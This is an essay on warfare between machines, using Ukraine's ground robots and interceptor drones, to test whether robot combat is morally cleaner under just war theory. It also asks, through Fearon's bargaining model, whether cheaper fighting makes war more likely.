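# Warfare between machines and the ethics of going to war

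## Machine combat and the tests of a just war

In machine-on-machine combat, both the weapons and their targets are unmanned. Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States fielded crude unmanned ground vehicles nearly a century ago, according to Washington Monthly (2026), but Ukraine, at war with Russia, is the first country to use ground robots in large numbers. Some people hold that such fighting is morally cleaner than ordinary war because no soldier dies when one machine destroys another. Judging that claim requires knowing what the machines do in a present-day war and understanding the outline of just war theory, the tradition of moral argument about when a state may start a war and how it may fight one.

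### Three arrangements

People use the phrase "robot war" for three quite different arrangements.

Machines may fight people, as they did in the Ukrainian city of Kupiansk in late February 2026. Russian soldiers there were using a school to store ammunition and shelter a drone team behind netted windows. The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives the account of Andrii Kopach, the Ukrainian officer who planned the attack. One ground robot fired rockets that forced the soldiers back from the windows. Two more drove up to or into the building and exploded, setting off the ammunition. The school collapsed with at least nine men inside, and an aerial drone killed the one who crawled out. Ukrainian drivers and pilots controlled the machines from a city far from the front.

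Machines may also fight machines. In early November 2026 Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots had advanced on Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. According to the Russian breakdown that Defense Express passes on in *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, 18 carried anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were built to blow themselves up. No Ukrainian infantry took part, and the Russians say that massed aerial drones stopped the advance, as the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал recounts in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* ("The first assault in history using only robots"). Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also judges that the Russian drones won. Most of the details come from the Russian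 side, which claims the victory. Interceptor drones, which destroy attacking drones, are a simpler example of machines fighting machines, because the robots near Lyman were heading for positions held by soldiers and would have fought people if they had got through.

The remaining arrangement is a mixed war, in which machines fight in front while people operate, repair and supply them, and often follow them in. Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi, in the same Lyman area in September and October 2026, was an example. Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook more than 176 square kilometres, and the commander of its robot strike unit told 24 Канал that robots had handled up to 80 percent of supply work and 90 percent of the evacuation of wounded. Robots also cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground, as Axe (2026) stresses in *Armored assaults aren't dead*. The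 operation also caused human casualties. UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi, Phase Three* gives Russian losses of 2,000 troops, with more than 250 taken prisoner, though Ukrainian figures for enemy losses call for caution.

### Remote operation and autonomy

A remotely operated weapon is unmanned, and a person chooses its targets from a distance. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. Some weapons do not fit neatly into either category.

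In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus classifies weapons by the operator's role. The operator of an "in-the-loop" weapon makes each decision to use force as it arises, while the operator of an "on-the-loop" weapon stands by and can override it. An "out-of-the-loop" weapon has no operator after launch, though somebody must still program its mission. Leveringhaus finds no sharp line between automated and autonomous machines, but autonomous ones respond more flexibly to their surroundings, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. An autonomous weapon programmed to destroy enemy tanks would attack only tanks, but nobody could say beforehand which tank, or where, or when.

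A machine can also do some jobs by itself and leave others to a person. 24 Канал describes a tactic in which heavy aerial drones drop ground robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then drive themselves to preset targets. Because a person has picked the targets, the robots are not autonomous weapons by the definition above.

Reporters are often careless about whether a machine is autonomous or remotely controlled. When three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian gun-carrying robot in January 2026, Euromaidan Press called the machine autonomous in *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers*. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes what appears to be the same robot as remotely piloted. For Ukraine's ground robots in general, it is safer to assume what IntelliNews reports in *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using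 soldiers in a battlefield first*, that people control them over radio links that an enemy can jam. Some aerial weapons have more autonomy, and Defense One (2026) describes Russian one-way attack drones as increasingly autonomous.

### How much of the fighting Ukraine has handed to ground robots

Ukraine's army carried out about 2,900 ground-robot missions in November 2025 and 7,511 in January 2026, according to The Star. The monthly count reached 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and 31,398 in October, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The number has grown because first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, have made a belt on either side of the front too deadly for ordinary vehicles to bring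 up supplies or fetch the wounded.

Farrell describes the vast majority of robot missions as simple supply runs. The defence ministry's count of about 9,000 missions in March 2026 includes supply and evacuation, although The Star attributes a matching figure to armed robots. By September, robots with gun turrets had made only "dozens" of assaults, according to UNITED24 Media, compared with more than 111,000 missions of all kinds since January. Other robots attack by carrying a bomb and exploding with it. NC13, the robot strike unit of the Third Army Corps, runs operations almost daily, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report, but attacks remain a small part of the total. The ministry's numbers also come from a scheme in which units earn points for each successful mission and exchange them for equipment, which gives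 units an incentive to log their runs.

Ukraine's Third Army Corps hoped to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026, and Ukraine planned to contract for at least 50,000 ground robots that year. That is far fewer than the more than seven million aerial drones that Washington Monthly expects the country to make in the same year. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) predicts that ground robots will matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future, partly because wheeled and tracked vehicles move poorly over broken ground under fire. The Reuters reporters add that robots cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can.

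Russia also uses ground robots. Ukraine said in November 2026 that it had hit more than 4,000 of them that year, and that the losses were forcing Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's count is lower, at 3,213 since 2022, so the first figure may include robots that survived a hit. If the effect on supply runs is real, it matters morally, because an attack that destroys only a machine can still lead to a person taking its place.

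### One assault, hour by hour

The best-documented assault without infantry failed. Tamar Jacoby, a Kyiv-based analyst, watched it from NC13's operations room one night in the summer of 2026 and described it in Washington Monthly. Three ground robots, each about a metre long and packed with explosives, were supposed to blow up a Russian bunker.

The crew of a mission commander, three operators with hand controllers and a navigator sat in a darkened building about 50 kilometres from the target. Other soldiers were plotting the route from satellite pictures when Jacoby arrived, shortly after 11 p.m. The unit's deputy commander and the officer in charge of its exploding ground robots were also there. The head of the repair workshop told Jacoby that each robot had a camera and a satellite internet link, and thought somebody could have driven it from New York.

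By midnight the robots were moving at the pace of a fast walk. They would cover about 30 kilometres in five hours, so another crew had presumably set them down well forward of the command post, though Jacoby does not mention one. The operators steered by grainy black-and-white video through grass and along dirt roads. After sunrise, just past four, an aerial drone began sending live video, and someone must have been flying that too. The mission commander called out turns. The robots drove around several Russian FPV drones that lay waiting on the ground, and around what the crew took to be mines.

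At about five, with the target a few kilometres off, the operator of the leading robot saw something suspicious in a tree line and backed up, bringing the robot close to the others. Russian soldiers had spotted the convoy. A single aerial drone destroyed two robots, and their explosion destroyed the third. The crew held a short review, packed up and went home to sleep. "They're machines, not soldiers," the officer in charge of the exploding robots told Jacoby. "We can afford to lose them."

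The robots had been sent to kill Russian soldiers in a bunker, and the drone that stopped them presumably had a Russian pilot. Jacoby reports no deaths on either side. Although the last few seconds were combat between machines, the night's operation as a whole was an attempt by one group of people to kill another.

When such an assault succeeds, people still have to finish it. In July 2025 the same unit struck a dugout in the Kharkiv region with an FPV drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines. As a second robot closed in, two surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign offering surrender, and a small drone led them toward the Ukrainian lines. Infantry then took the position, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*. President Volodymyr Zelensky presented this skirmish as a historic first in April 2026.

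Machine assaults can require many people. *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (The Kyiv Independent, 2025) reports that just under 100 soldiers launched about 30 drones, each with its own pilot, in an early assault of this kind near Lyptsi in December 2024. After the Kupiansk attack, the National Guard pointed to the dozens of planners, scouts, engineers, mechanics and signallers behind the footage, in a statement quoted in Khomenko's *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video*. Some of these people work near the front. DW visited a basement command post a few kilometres from it. NC13 held a stretch of the line for 45 days with one gun-carrying robot, whose operators sat four kilometres back. Robots cut the number of soldiers an army loses far more than the number it needs, as Trench Art argues in *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault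 Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*.

### The tests of a just war

Modern just war theory, which owes much to Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), separates the question of whether going to war is justified (*jus ad bellum*) from the question of how a war may be fought (*jus in bello*). On Walzer's view, a soldier can fight by the rules in a war that the state should never have begun, and a state with an excellent cause can fight criminally.

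Most lists of the *ad bellum* tests have six entries, and a state is normally expected to pass them all:

- Just cause. The state must have a grave wrong to resist or put right. Defence against armed attack is the case that almost everyone accepts.
- Legitimate authority. The decision must come from a body entitled to commit the whole community to war, which usually means a government acting within its own constitution.
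- Right intention. The state must fight for the sake of its just cause, and not use that cause as cover for seizing land or taking revenge.
- Last resort. A state may start a war only when no less harmful means is likely to work. It need not first try every hopeless alternative.
- Proportionality. The harm that the war is expected to cause must not outweigh the good it is expected to achieve. On the usual view the enemy's dead count in this sum as well as one's own.
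- Reasonable chance of success. A state should not spend lives on a war that it has almost no prospect of winning.

The two main *in bello* rules apply to each attack. Under the rule of discrimination, fighters may aim at enemy combatants and military objects but never at civilians. Under *in bello* proportionality, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Leveringhaus illustrates the difference with two bombers. One bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, which violates discrimination even if the war ends sooner. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some people who live nearby will die, and may act permissibly if the factory matters enough and the bomber takes due care to spare them.

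"Proportionality" refers to two different assessments, one of a whole war and one of a single attack. The loss of three robots in a field hardly matters in assessing an attack, because a robot is not a civilian. It does count in assessing the war, along with everything else the war destroys, and a government, not a crew with hand controllers, decides whether to accept that loss. Leveringhaus observes that most of the ethical debate about autonomous weapons has been about conduct in war, and less about the decision to begin one.

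No two sides have ever fought a war with machines alone, so nobody can yet check these tests against one. The evidence comes from one-sided drone campaigns, wars like Ukraine's that mix soldiers and machines, wargames, and surveys.

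## The argument that machine combat is morally cleaner

An early version of the claim came out of a staffing problem. In 2006 the US military kept a human operator attached to every armed unmanned system so that no machine would kill somebody by accident. John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Navy's surface warfare centre in Dahlgren, complained in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* that this made large fleets of such machines too expensive and hurt their performance. He proposed letting "the machines target other machines" and letting men target men.

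### Canning's bow, arrow and archer

Under this plan an autonomous machine would find, identify and destroy enemy weapons on the battlefield without aiming at the people using them. If commanders needed to attack a person, for instance to disable the enemy's command structure, a human operator would take over by remote control. Before destroying a weapon, the machine would warn whoever was holding it, perhaps through a long-range loudspeaker. It could also drive the person off with a non-lethal device such as a beam that heats the skin. An enemy soldier could then choose to abandon the weapon rather than die using it.

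Canning's proposal is a voluntary limit, stricter than the law of war requires. Canning quotes an air force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who saw no legal difference in many situations between aiming at a gun and aiming at the person holding it. Canning hoped the limit would quiet political and legal objections to arming autonomous machines at all.

Canning cites as precedents several weapons that the United States had already fielded. The Phalanx gun on warships fires automatically at incoming missiles, and the Patriot system can do the same on land. The CAPTOR mine waited on the seabed and released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. An anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile flew toward an area and searched for its target there. Canning describes each of these as attacking the bow or the arrow and never the archer, and writes that "People may still die, but as a secondary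 consequence."

That admission covers very different cases. A Phalanx gun destroys missiles, which have nobody inside, but a torpedo that hits a submarine will probably drown the crew, even though the submarine is described as the target. Most of the proposal's moral appeal comes from letting people save themselves by giving up their weapons, and neither naval weapon offers that choice. A soldier can drop a rifle if the warning is audible, comprehensible and early enough, but a submarine's crew has no equivalent option. Canning also wants the robots to defend themselves by "killing the source" of incoming fire, arguing that whoever is shooting has already shown hostile intent. Unless "the source" means only the gun, this would again make the person firing it a target.

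### Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk

Canning was mainly concerned with the people a weapon is used against. The philosopher Bradley Strawser began with the soldiers on one's own side in "Moral Predators" (2010), a defence of remotely operated aircraft. His principle of unnecessary risk holds that it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk for a good goal unless the risk helps to achieve that goal in a way no safer means could match. Under this principle, an officer would be wrong to send a technician to defuse a bomb if a remotely controlled robot could do it as well.

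Strawser argues that militaries have a duty to replace pilots with remotely operated aircraft, and that anyone who wants to keep a pilot in danger must justify it. The duty holds only when the military action is itself just, so a commander on an unjust mission must call it off rather than carry it out remotely. The machine must also do the job without a significant loss of capability and respect the rules on conduct in war at least as well as the crew it replaces. Protecting pilots by killing more bystanders would violate demands of justice that the duty does not override. Soldiers can also have a good reason to face danger, as when they walk up to a house to find out whether a family is inside, unless a machine can find out just as reliably.

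Paul Kahn, a legal scholar, argues that soldiers may kill one another only because each side puts the other at risk. That argument does not apply to combat in which nobody dies, which is one reason defenders of military robots find it easier to justify machines that fight machines than machines that hunt people.

Nathan Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots* also starts from the fact that a robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer to a suspect, wait longer and hold its fire until it is sure. Defenders of lethal autonomous weapons count this as a great advantage. Wood accepts all their factual claims but asks why such a capable machine would need to kill at all. If it can risk being shot at while it disables or captures an enemy, killing that enemy is unnecessary, and both morality and the law of war forbid unnecessary suffering. Wood therefore accepts autonomous weapons but rejects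 lethal ones. Canning reached a similar position through arguments about budgets and fleet sizes.

The argument's weak point is that the robots Wood imagines differ from those that armies own. The Ukrainian robots that took Russian prisoners were armed, and robots known to be harmless would probably have taken none.

### The argument set out

Taken together, these ideas give the claim a form that is hard to dismiss:

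1. When the weapons and their targets are all unmanned, the exchange between them kills and injures nobody.
2. A machine has no interests of its own, so destroying one does not wrong it.
3. Putting people in mortal danger, on either side, needs a justification, and danger that achieves nothing extra has none.
4. In some fights, machines can achieve the same legitimate military purpose that soldiers would have achieved.
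5. In those fights, therefore, it is morally better to set machines against machines than soldiers against soldiers, and a commander who has the choice should take it.

The conclusion compares two ways of conducting the same fight for the same purpose, so it does not depend on robots being wiser or kinder than soldiers. That claim belongs to a separate argument that is often made alongside it. Wood reports a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General in which only 47 percent of American soldiers and 38 percent of marines who had served in Iraq agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Angry respondents were twice as likely to behave unethically as calm ones. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and others infer that machines, which feel no anger, would commit fewer crimes. The survey is good evidence about soldiers in wars between people, but it did not test how robots would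 perform in their place.

### Interceptor drones over Ukrainian cities

The best real-world example is the defence of Ukrainian cities against Russia's Shahed-type attack drones. These propeller-driven aircraft carry a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms or more to preset coordinates and explode on arrival. Ukrainian crews guide small, fast interceptor drones into them. An interceptor costs a few thousand dollars and an attack drone tens of thousands, so defenders can afford to use interceptors in large numbers, which they could not do with Patriot missiles.

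Each step of the argument holds up well here. Nobody is aboard either aircraft. The purpose is as legitimate as any in war, since a drone that gets through may hit an apartment block. The interceptor also takes over a dangerous task from people. In June 2025 Maksym Ustymenko, a Ukrainian F-16 pilot, died while helping to fight off a mass air attack. He had shot down seven targets, and damage from the last one brought down his jet. If an interceptor could have done that work equally well, sending a pilot was wrong under Strawser's principle. In Canning's terms, an interceptor targets the arrow, and this arrow has no submariners inside it.

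Machine combat still causes some harm. Wreckage falls on the people below, sometimes with the warhead still live, so crews try to intercept over open ground. The crews also become worthwhile targets.

Much of the case's strength also comes from the other side's conduct. Destroying an attack drone is good because the drone was on its way to kill somebody. If both sides sent unmanned aircraft to shoot each other down over an empty sea, the exchange would be just as bloodless, but nobody on the ground would be safer. Interceptors are therefore strong evidence that machines can protect people from machines, but much weaker evidence that two armies could settle a dispute by machine combat and leave people out of it.

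### The same line in proposals for a treaty

Canning wanted autonomous machines to attack only things so that the navy could have more of them, whereas campaigners want a similar limit so that there are fewer such machines. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by a British arms-control group, argued for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people* (2023) objects that such weapons would process human beings as patterns of data. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, has proposed the most detailed version of the limit. Since 2021 it has asked states for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or are triggered by them, and those whose effects a user cannot predict. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects and under tight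 limits.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) argues that whoever switches on an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make will be lawful, even though a person's legal status can change within seconds. Soldiers become protected when they raise both hands in surrender or fall wounded and defenceless. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one bringing it up to fire. A tank, however, is a military object for as long as it exists. The ICRC calls such things military objectives "by nature" and wants to confine autonomous weapons to them. It would not allow attacks on a civilian bus that an army has borrowed to move troops, because the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it.

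There is also an ethical reason. The ICRC argues in its March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* that killing people by a machine process undermines both the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person it is used against.

Both sides of this unlikely agreement cite landmines. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which a footstep can set off, but no comparable ban covers anti-vehicle mines. Canning takes this as support for targeting weapons rather than the people who use them, and explains the difference by saying that anti-personnel mines stay deadly for decades. That explanation fits badly, since buried anti-tank mines can also stay deadly. The ICRC gives a better one. States first tried fences, monitoring and time limits, found that mines triggered by people still struck civilians indiscriminately, and banned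 them outright in 1997.

The ICRC does not share Canning's optimism. Its June 2026 appeal, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, notes that promoters of new military technology often promise more humane and precise weapons, but that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought civilians widespread devastation. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects as a way to keep control over force, and it offers no assurance that the resulting wars will be clean. Another of its proposed limits, that autonomous weapons operate only where no civilians are present, would count against the best case for machine combat. Interceptors that a pilot steers all the way are not autonomous weapons, but an interceptor that chose its own targets above Kyiv would fall under this limit, even if it attacked only drones. A treaty would need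 some allowance for air defence, or the limit could leave civilians less protected.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, is the main forum for discussing autonomous weapons, and its expert group worked on draft rules from 2024 to 2026. By August 2026 the draft neither banned targeting people nor limited targets to military objectives by nature, although earlier versions had included that limit. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to add both rules but accepted the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

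The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, and by the midpoint the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the final night from the standpoint of an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" too. Both phrases were out of the text by 3:30 a.m. on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament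 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Apart from the ban on anti-personnel mines, no treaty obliges states to keep autonomous weapons away from people.

### Crews, operators and the machines themselves

Canning and the ICRC both distinguish people from objects, but many military objects have people inside them. The ICRC's list of military objectives by nature includes tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. A destroyer carries about 300 sailors. An autonomous missile that sinks a destroyer complies with the proposed ban on targeting people because its target is an object, yet it may kill more people at once than an armed ground robot would in a year.

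The ICRC's reasons for distinguishing between people and objects as targets still hold, because they concern what a user can know in advance, and a warship remains a lawful target in a way that a bus does not. But part of its argument about surrender also applies to crews, because a tank whose crew has decided to surrender has the same shape and heat signature as one whose crew is about to fire. The distinction between people and objects therefore cannot support the claim that nobody gets hurt. That claim needs a stricter distinction, between targets with people inside and targets without.

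Machines sometimes mistake a crewed target for an uncrewed one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as missiles, killing three airmen on their own side. Canning's 2006 presentation lists Patriot among the weapons that target the bow or the arrow. This kind of mistake would be easier to make where manned and unmanned vehicles share the sky or the road, as they constantly do in Ukraine. A ground robot may be empty, or it may be carrying a wounded soldier to the rear, and destroying it then endangers him directly. Destroying an empty robot on its way to collect a wounded soldier may leave him lying where he fell.

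Operators are a larger difficulty, because a remotely operated weapon still has a person controlling it from further back. An army gains more by killing a skilled crew than by shooting down one cheap drone after another, and Ukrainian crews have worked from positions a few kilometres behind the front. Canning's plan allows such attacks. It keeps machines from choosing human targets but leaves human operators free to attack people whenever commanders find it necessary. It would reduce the killing only if armies rarely used that option, and the plan gives them no reason to hold back. Full autonomy would remove the operators from the engagement, but not the programmers, mechanics and commanders.

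The premise that machines cannot be wronged is stronger. Wood warns against talk of "robot soldiers" because it invites people to apply rules for combatants to weapons, and repeats the roboticist Noel Sharkey's comparison that military robots are closer to a washing machine than to the Terminator. That seems clearly right for the machines now in Ukraine, such as interceptor drones. It could become wrong if engineers built weapons that could suffer or had interests of their own, since a battle between such machines would have victims on the battlefield.

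But the loss of a machine can matter even if the machine is not wronged. Wood writes that there is no moral loss when a cautious robot gets itself destroyed, but concedes in a footnote that this may not be strictly true, because the money for a replacement could have helped people elsewhere. The loss of one robot matters very little in this respect, and Wood is surely right that it should not outweigh a life, but the loss of tens of thousands matters much more.

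### A cleaner fight and a justified war

With these corrections, the argument supports the modest conclusion that it is better for machines to do the fighting when a fight has to happen, both sides are unmanned, and machines can do the job. Strawser's principle and the example of the Ukrainian interceptors both support this.

The argument does not show that going to war with machines is easier to justify, which is a question of *jus ad bellum*, because its fourth premise assumes that the war has a legitimate purpose. Suppose a state seizes a neighbour's uninhabited island with a fleet of robots and meets only robots there. Nobody dies, but the seizure is still theft, because the state had no just cause. Had it sent marines, it would have committed the same wrong and also put lives at risk, so using robots made the aggression less bad but no more permissible. Similarly, Russia's attack drones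 carry no pilots, but that does not improve Russia's case for launching them.

An aggressor also cannot guarantee that only machines will fight. That depends on the victim having enough machines of its own and accepting their loss without sending people to replace them. A country with no robot army would meet the invading robots with soldiers or armed civilians. A government that expects a bloodless war is therefore relying on a prediction about its enemy. If that expectation makes governments more willing to start wars, more people could die overall even if each war kills fewer.

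## Whether cheaper fighting makes war more likely

A government that expects to lose only machines might start a war it would otherwise have avoided. Whether this is likely depends on why governments fight at all, which is hard to explain because every war destroys things that the two sides could have kept. Both would do better to agree at the start to the terms they would have reached at the end. Much of the modern theory of this puzzle builds on a bargaining model in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The model gives some support to the fear that cheaper fighting brings more wars, but within the model low costs never cause a war by themselves.

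### The bargaining range

Two states, A and B, dispute something they could divide, such as a strip of land, whose total value is set at 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. The war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

A should accept any settlement that gives it more than *p* − *a*. B should accept any settlement that gives A less than *p* + *b*, because B then keeps more than it could expect from fighting. Any division between those two points, which Fearon calls the bargaining range, is better than war for both sides. The range's width is (*p* + *b*) − (*p* − *a*) = *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined costs.

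Fearon illustrates this with two people who may keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can refuse and go to "war", which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each person on average, which is $50 minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives each person more than $30 is therefore better for both than war.

The model rests on fairly mild assumptions. The two sides must be able to divide the prize, or to make up the difference with money or a concession on another issue, and leaders must not enjoy gambling with their territory. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker who bears the costs of war. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders collect the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he thinks such wars are very important in practice. That omission matters here because soldiers' deaths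 are one of the main reasons voters punish leaders for going to war, and robots reduce those deaths.

The costs in the model are also relative to the stakes, so a government that cares little about the strip of land has a high *a* even if it expects light losses. Robots lower *a* only if they reduce losses the government minds, whether in lives, money or votes.

Machines that spare soldiers therefore narrow the range of acceptable settlements without closing it. If each side's costs fell to 0.01 and both agreed about who would probably win, the range would still be 0.02 wide. Two sensible governments should be able to settle within it, but a range that narrow is dangerous because it leaves little room for mistakes.

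### How a mistake closes a narrow range

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A will accept no less than 0.6 minus its costs, and B will concede no more than 0.4 plus its own.

| Cost of war to each side | Least that A accepts | Most that B concedes | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Only an even split, which neither side prefers to war |
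| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |

A deal that both sides prefer to war exists only if their combined costs are larger than the gap between their estimates, which is 0.2 here. When those costs are high, two governments can misjudge their chances quite badly and still find a peace that suits both. Lower costs reduce this room for error, even if neither government becomes more aggressive or more foolish. This can happen when only one side has a robot army. If A's costs fall to 0.05 while B's stay at 0.15, the combined cost is 0.2 and the range of acceptable deals shrinks to a single point.

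Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances in a war, so such double optimism can arise only if each knows something that the other does not. They could clear up the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to hide its strengths or exaggerate them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Telling the Russians this would have done little good, because they had no reason to believe the claim.

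Robot armies look likely to produce disagreements of this kind. No two have ever fought a war, so planners have no record from which to estimate *p*. An army that proved to its rival how well its drones resist jamming would also help the rival jam them. Fearon adds that analysts may differ over what a new technology will do in battle. He calls this entirely plausible, but classes it as a limit on human reasoning, outside a strictly rational explanation of war.

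War is harder to avoid by bargaining when states' strength is secret than when their costs of fighting are, as Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory since Fearon. If the two sides agree on the balance of power and are unsure only how much each minds fighting, a mediator can propose dividing the prize in proportion to military strength, and both will accept. If they are unsure about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A weak state would claim to be strong to get a bigger share, so a strong state can get that share only by accepting some risk of war.

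Uncertainty about the other side's costs can still lead to war when nobody mediates, and cheap fighting makes this more likely. In another of Fearon's models, A takes a share of the prize and B must either accept it or fight. Suppose both sides know the odds are even, but A thinks war is equally likely to cost B 0.05 or 0.25. B will accept A taking 0.55 in either case, but will accept A taking 0.75 only if B's costs are high. If A takes 0.75, it has an even chance of keeping that share or fighting a war worth 0.5 − *a*, where *a* is A's cost of war. The average is 0.625 − *a*/2. If war costs A 0.20, this comes to 0.525, so A does better by taking 0.55. If robots cut A's cost to 0.05, the average rises to 0.60, so A does better by taking 0.75. The chance of war then rises from zero to one half, even though neither side has misjudged the odds of victory.

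Baliga and Sjöström model a related danger. A state can strengthen its bargaining position by moving into disputed territory and making it hard to leave, but if both states try this, they may end up in a war that neither wanted. In the model, the chance of war is always above zero if such a move costs little enough. Robots make the move cheaper, but they may also make it less convincing, since a government can abandon a few hundred machines with less embarrassment than a garrison of soldiers.

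### Three routes to war

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a RAND doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers in confrontation over a third country. In the model, better autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving a state's prospects of success, lowering the economic costs of war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. RAND describes each effect as a marginal incentive for America's competitors to use force against a third country, and says none is guaranteed.

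In Fearon's model, the three routes do not raise the risk of war equally. Better prospects of success raise *p*, and if both sides can see the change, the bargaining range moves but does not narrow. A state whose chances improve from 0.5 to 0.7 can demand more, and its rival should concede more. War follows only if the rival disbelieves the improvement or refuses to give up what it now holds. Lower economic costs narrow the range, as the table shows, and leave less room for misjudgement.

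Greater political benefits for leaders could do the most to raise the risk of war. Fearon's result assumes that both sides lose something by fighting. A leader who gains popularity from the war itself, whatever happens to the strip of land, may lose nothing overall or even come out ahead. If that net gain exceeds everything the other side would lose by fighting, no bargain can match it. Deaths among a country's own soldiers usually help limit such gains, and unmanned forces weaken that limit.

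### Cheap force as a deterrent

Cheaper fighting may also prevent wars by making a defender's threats easier to believe. Sterbenz and Trager (2019) analyze this in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*. A state will carry out a threat to fight if *pv* − *c* is greater than zero, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is how much it values what is in dispute, and *c* is its cost of war. Suppose that a large country promises to defend a small ally, values the ally at 1, and would win with probability 0.6. If its cost of war is 0.7, *pv* − *c* is −0.1 and the promise is a bluff. If the cost is 0.2, *pv* − *c* is 0.4 and the promise is sincere, so a potential attacker who understands this should be deterred.

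States have traditionally shown that they are not bluffing by doing something expensive, such as mobilising an army. They have also used tripwires, which are small forces stationed near an enemy's border. A tripwire force could not win a battle, but its deaths would draw its government into the war. Sterbenz and Trager argue that a powerful state facing a weak one will need such gestures less once it has autonomous weapons. It can move machines to the border, and the weak state will take the threat seriously because the powerful state would lose so little by using them.

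Sterbenz and Trager expect little change between equals. Sending machines may be cheap, but war will still do great damage if the opponent can wreck one's cities and factories, so states will still have to put people or a great deal of money at risk to be believed. This case matters most for large wars, and in it cheap machines neither deter very much nor spare states the damage of war. Even where the machines do help, Sterbenz and Trager expect states to stop using some old signals. States may then stake their reputations on particular crises more often, which in some cases would make conflict more likely.

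In *Cheap fights, credible threats*, Amy Zegart argues that armed drones have three advantages as tools of coercion. They can keep flying through a long conflict, make precise punishment seem certain, and change what war costs a state relative to its opponent. A survey of 259 foreign military officers supports her argument. It found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed and that drones could show resolve in new ways. The officers judged hypothetical threats, but they are the kind of people who would advise a threatened government.

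RAND's advice to the United States also relies on deterrence. To convince rivals that the United States would come to a third country's aid, RAND recommends technology that improves American prospects of success and lowers the cost of mobilising, in preference to technology that makes fighting cheaper.

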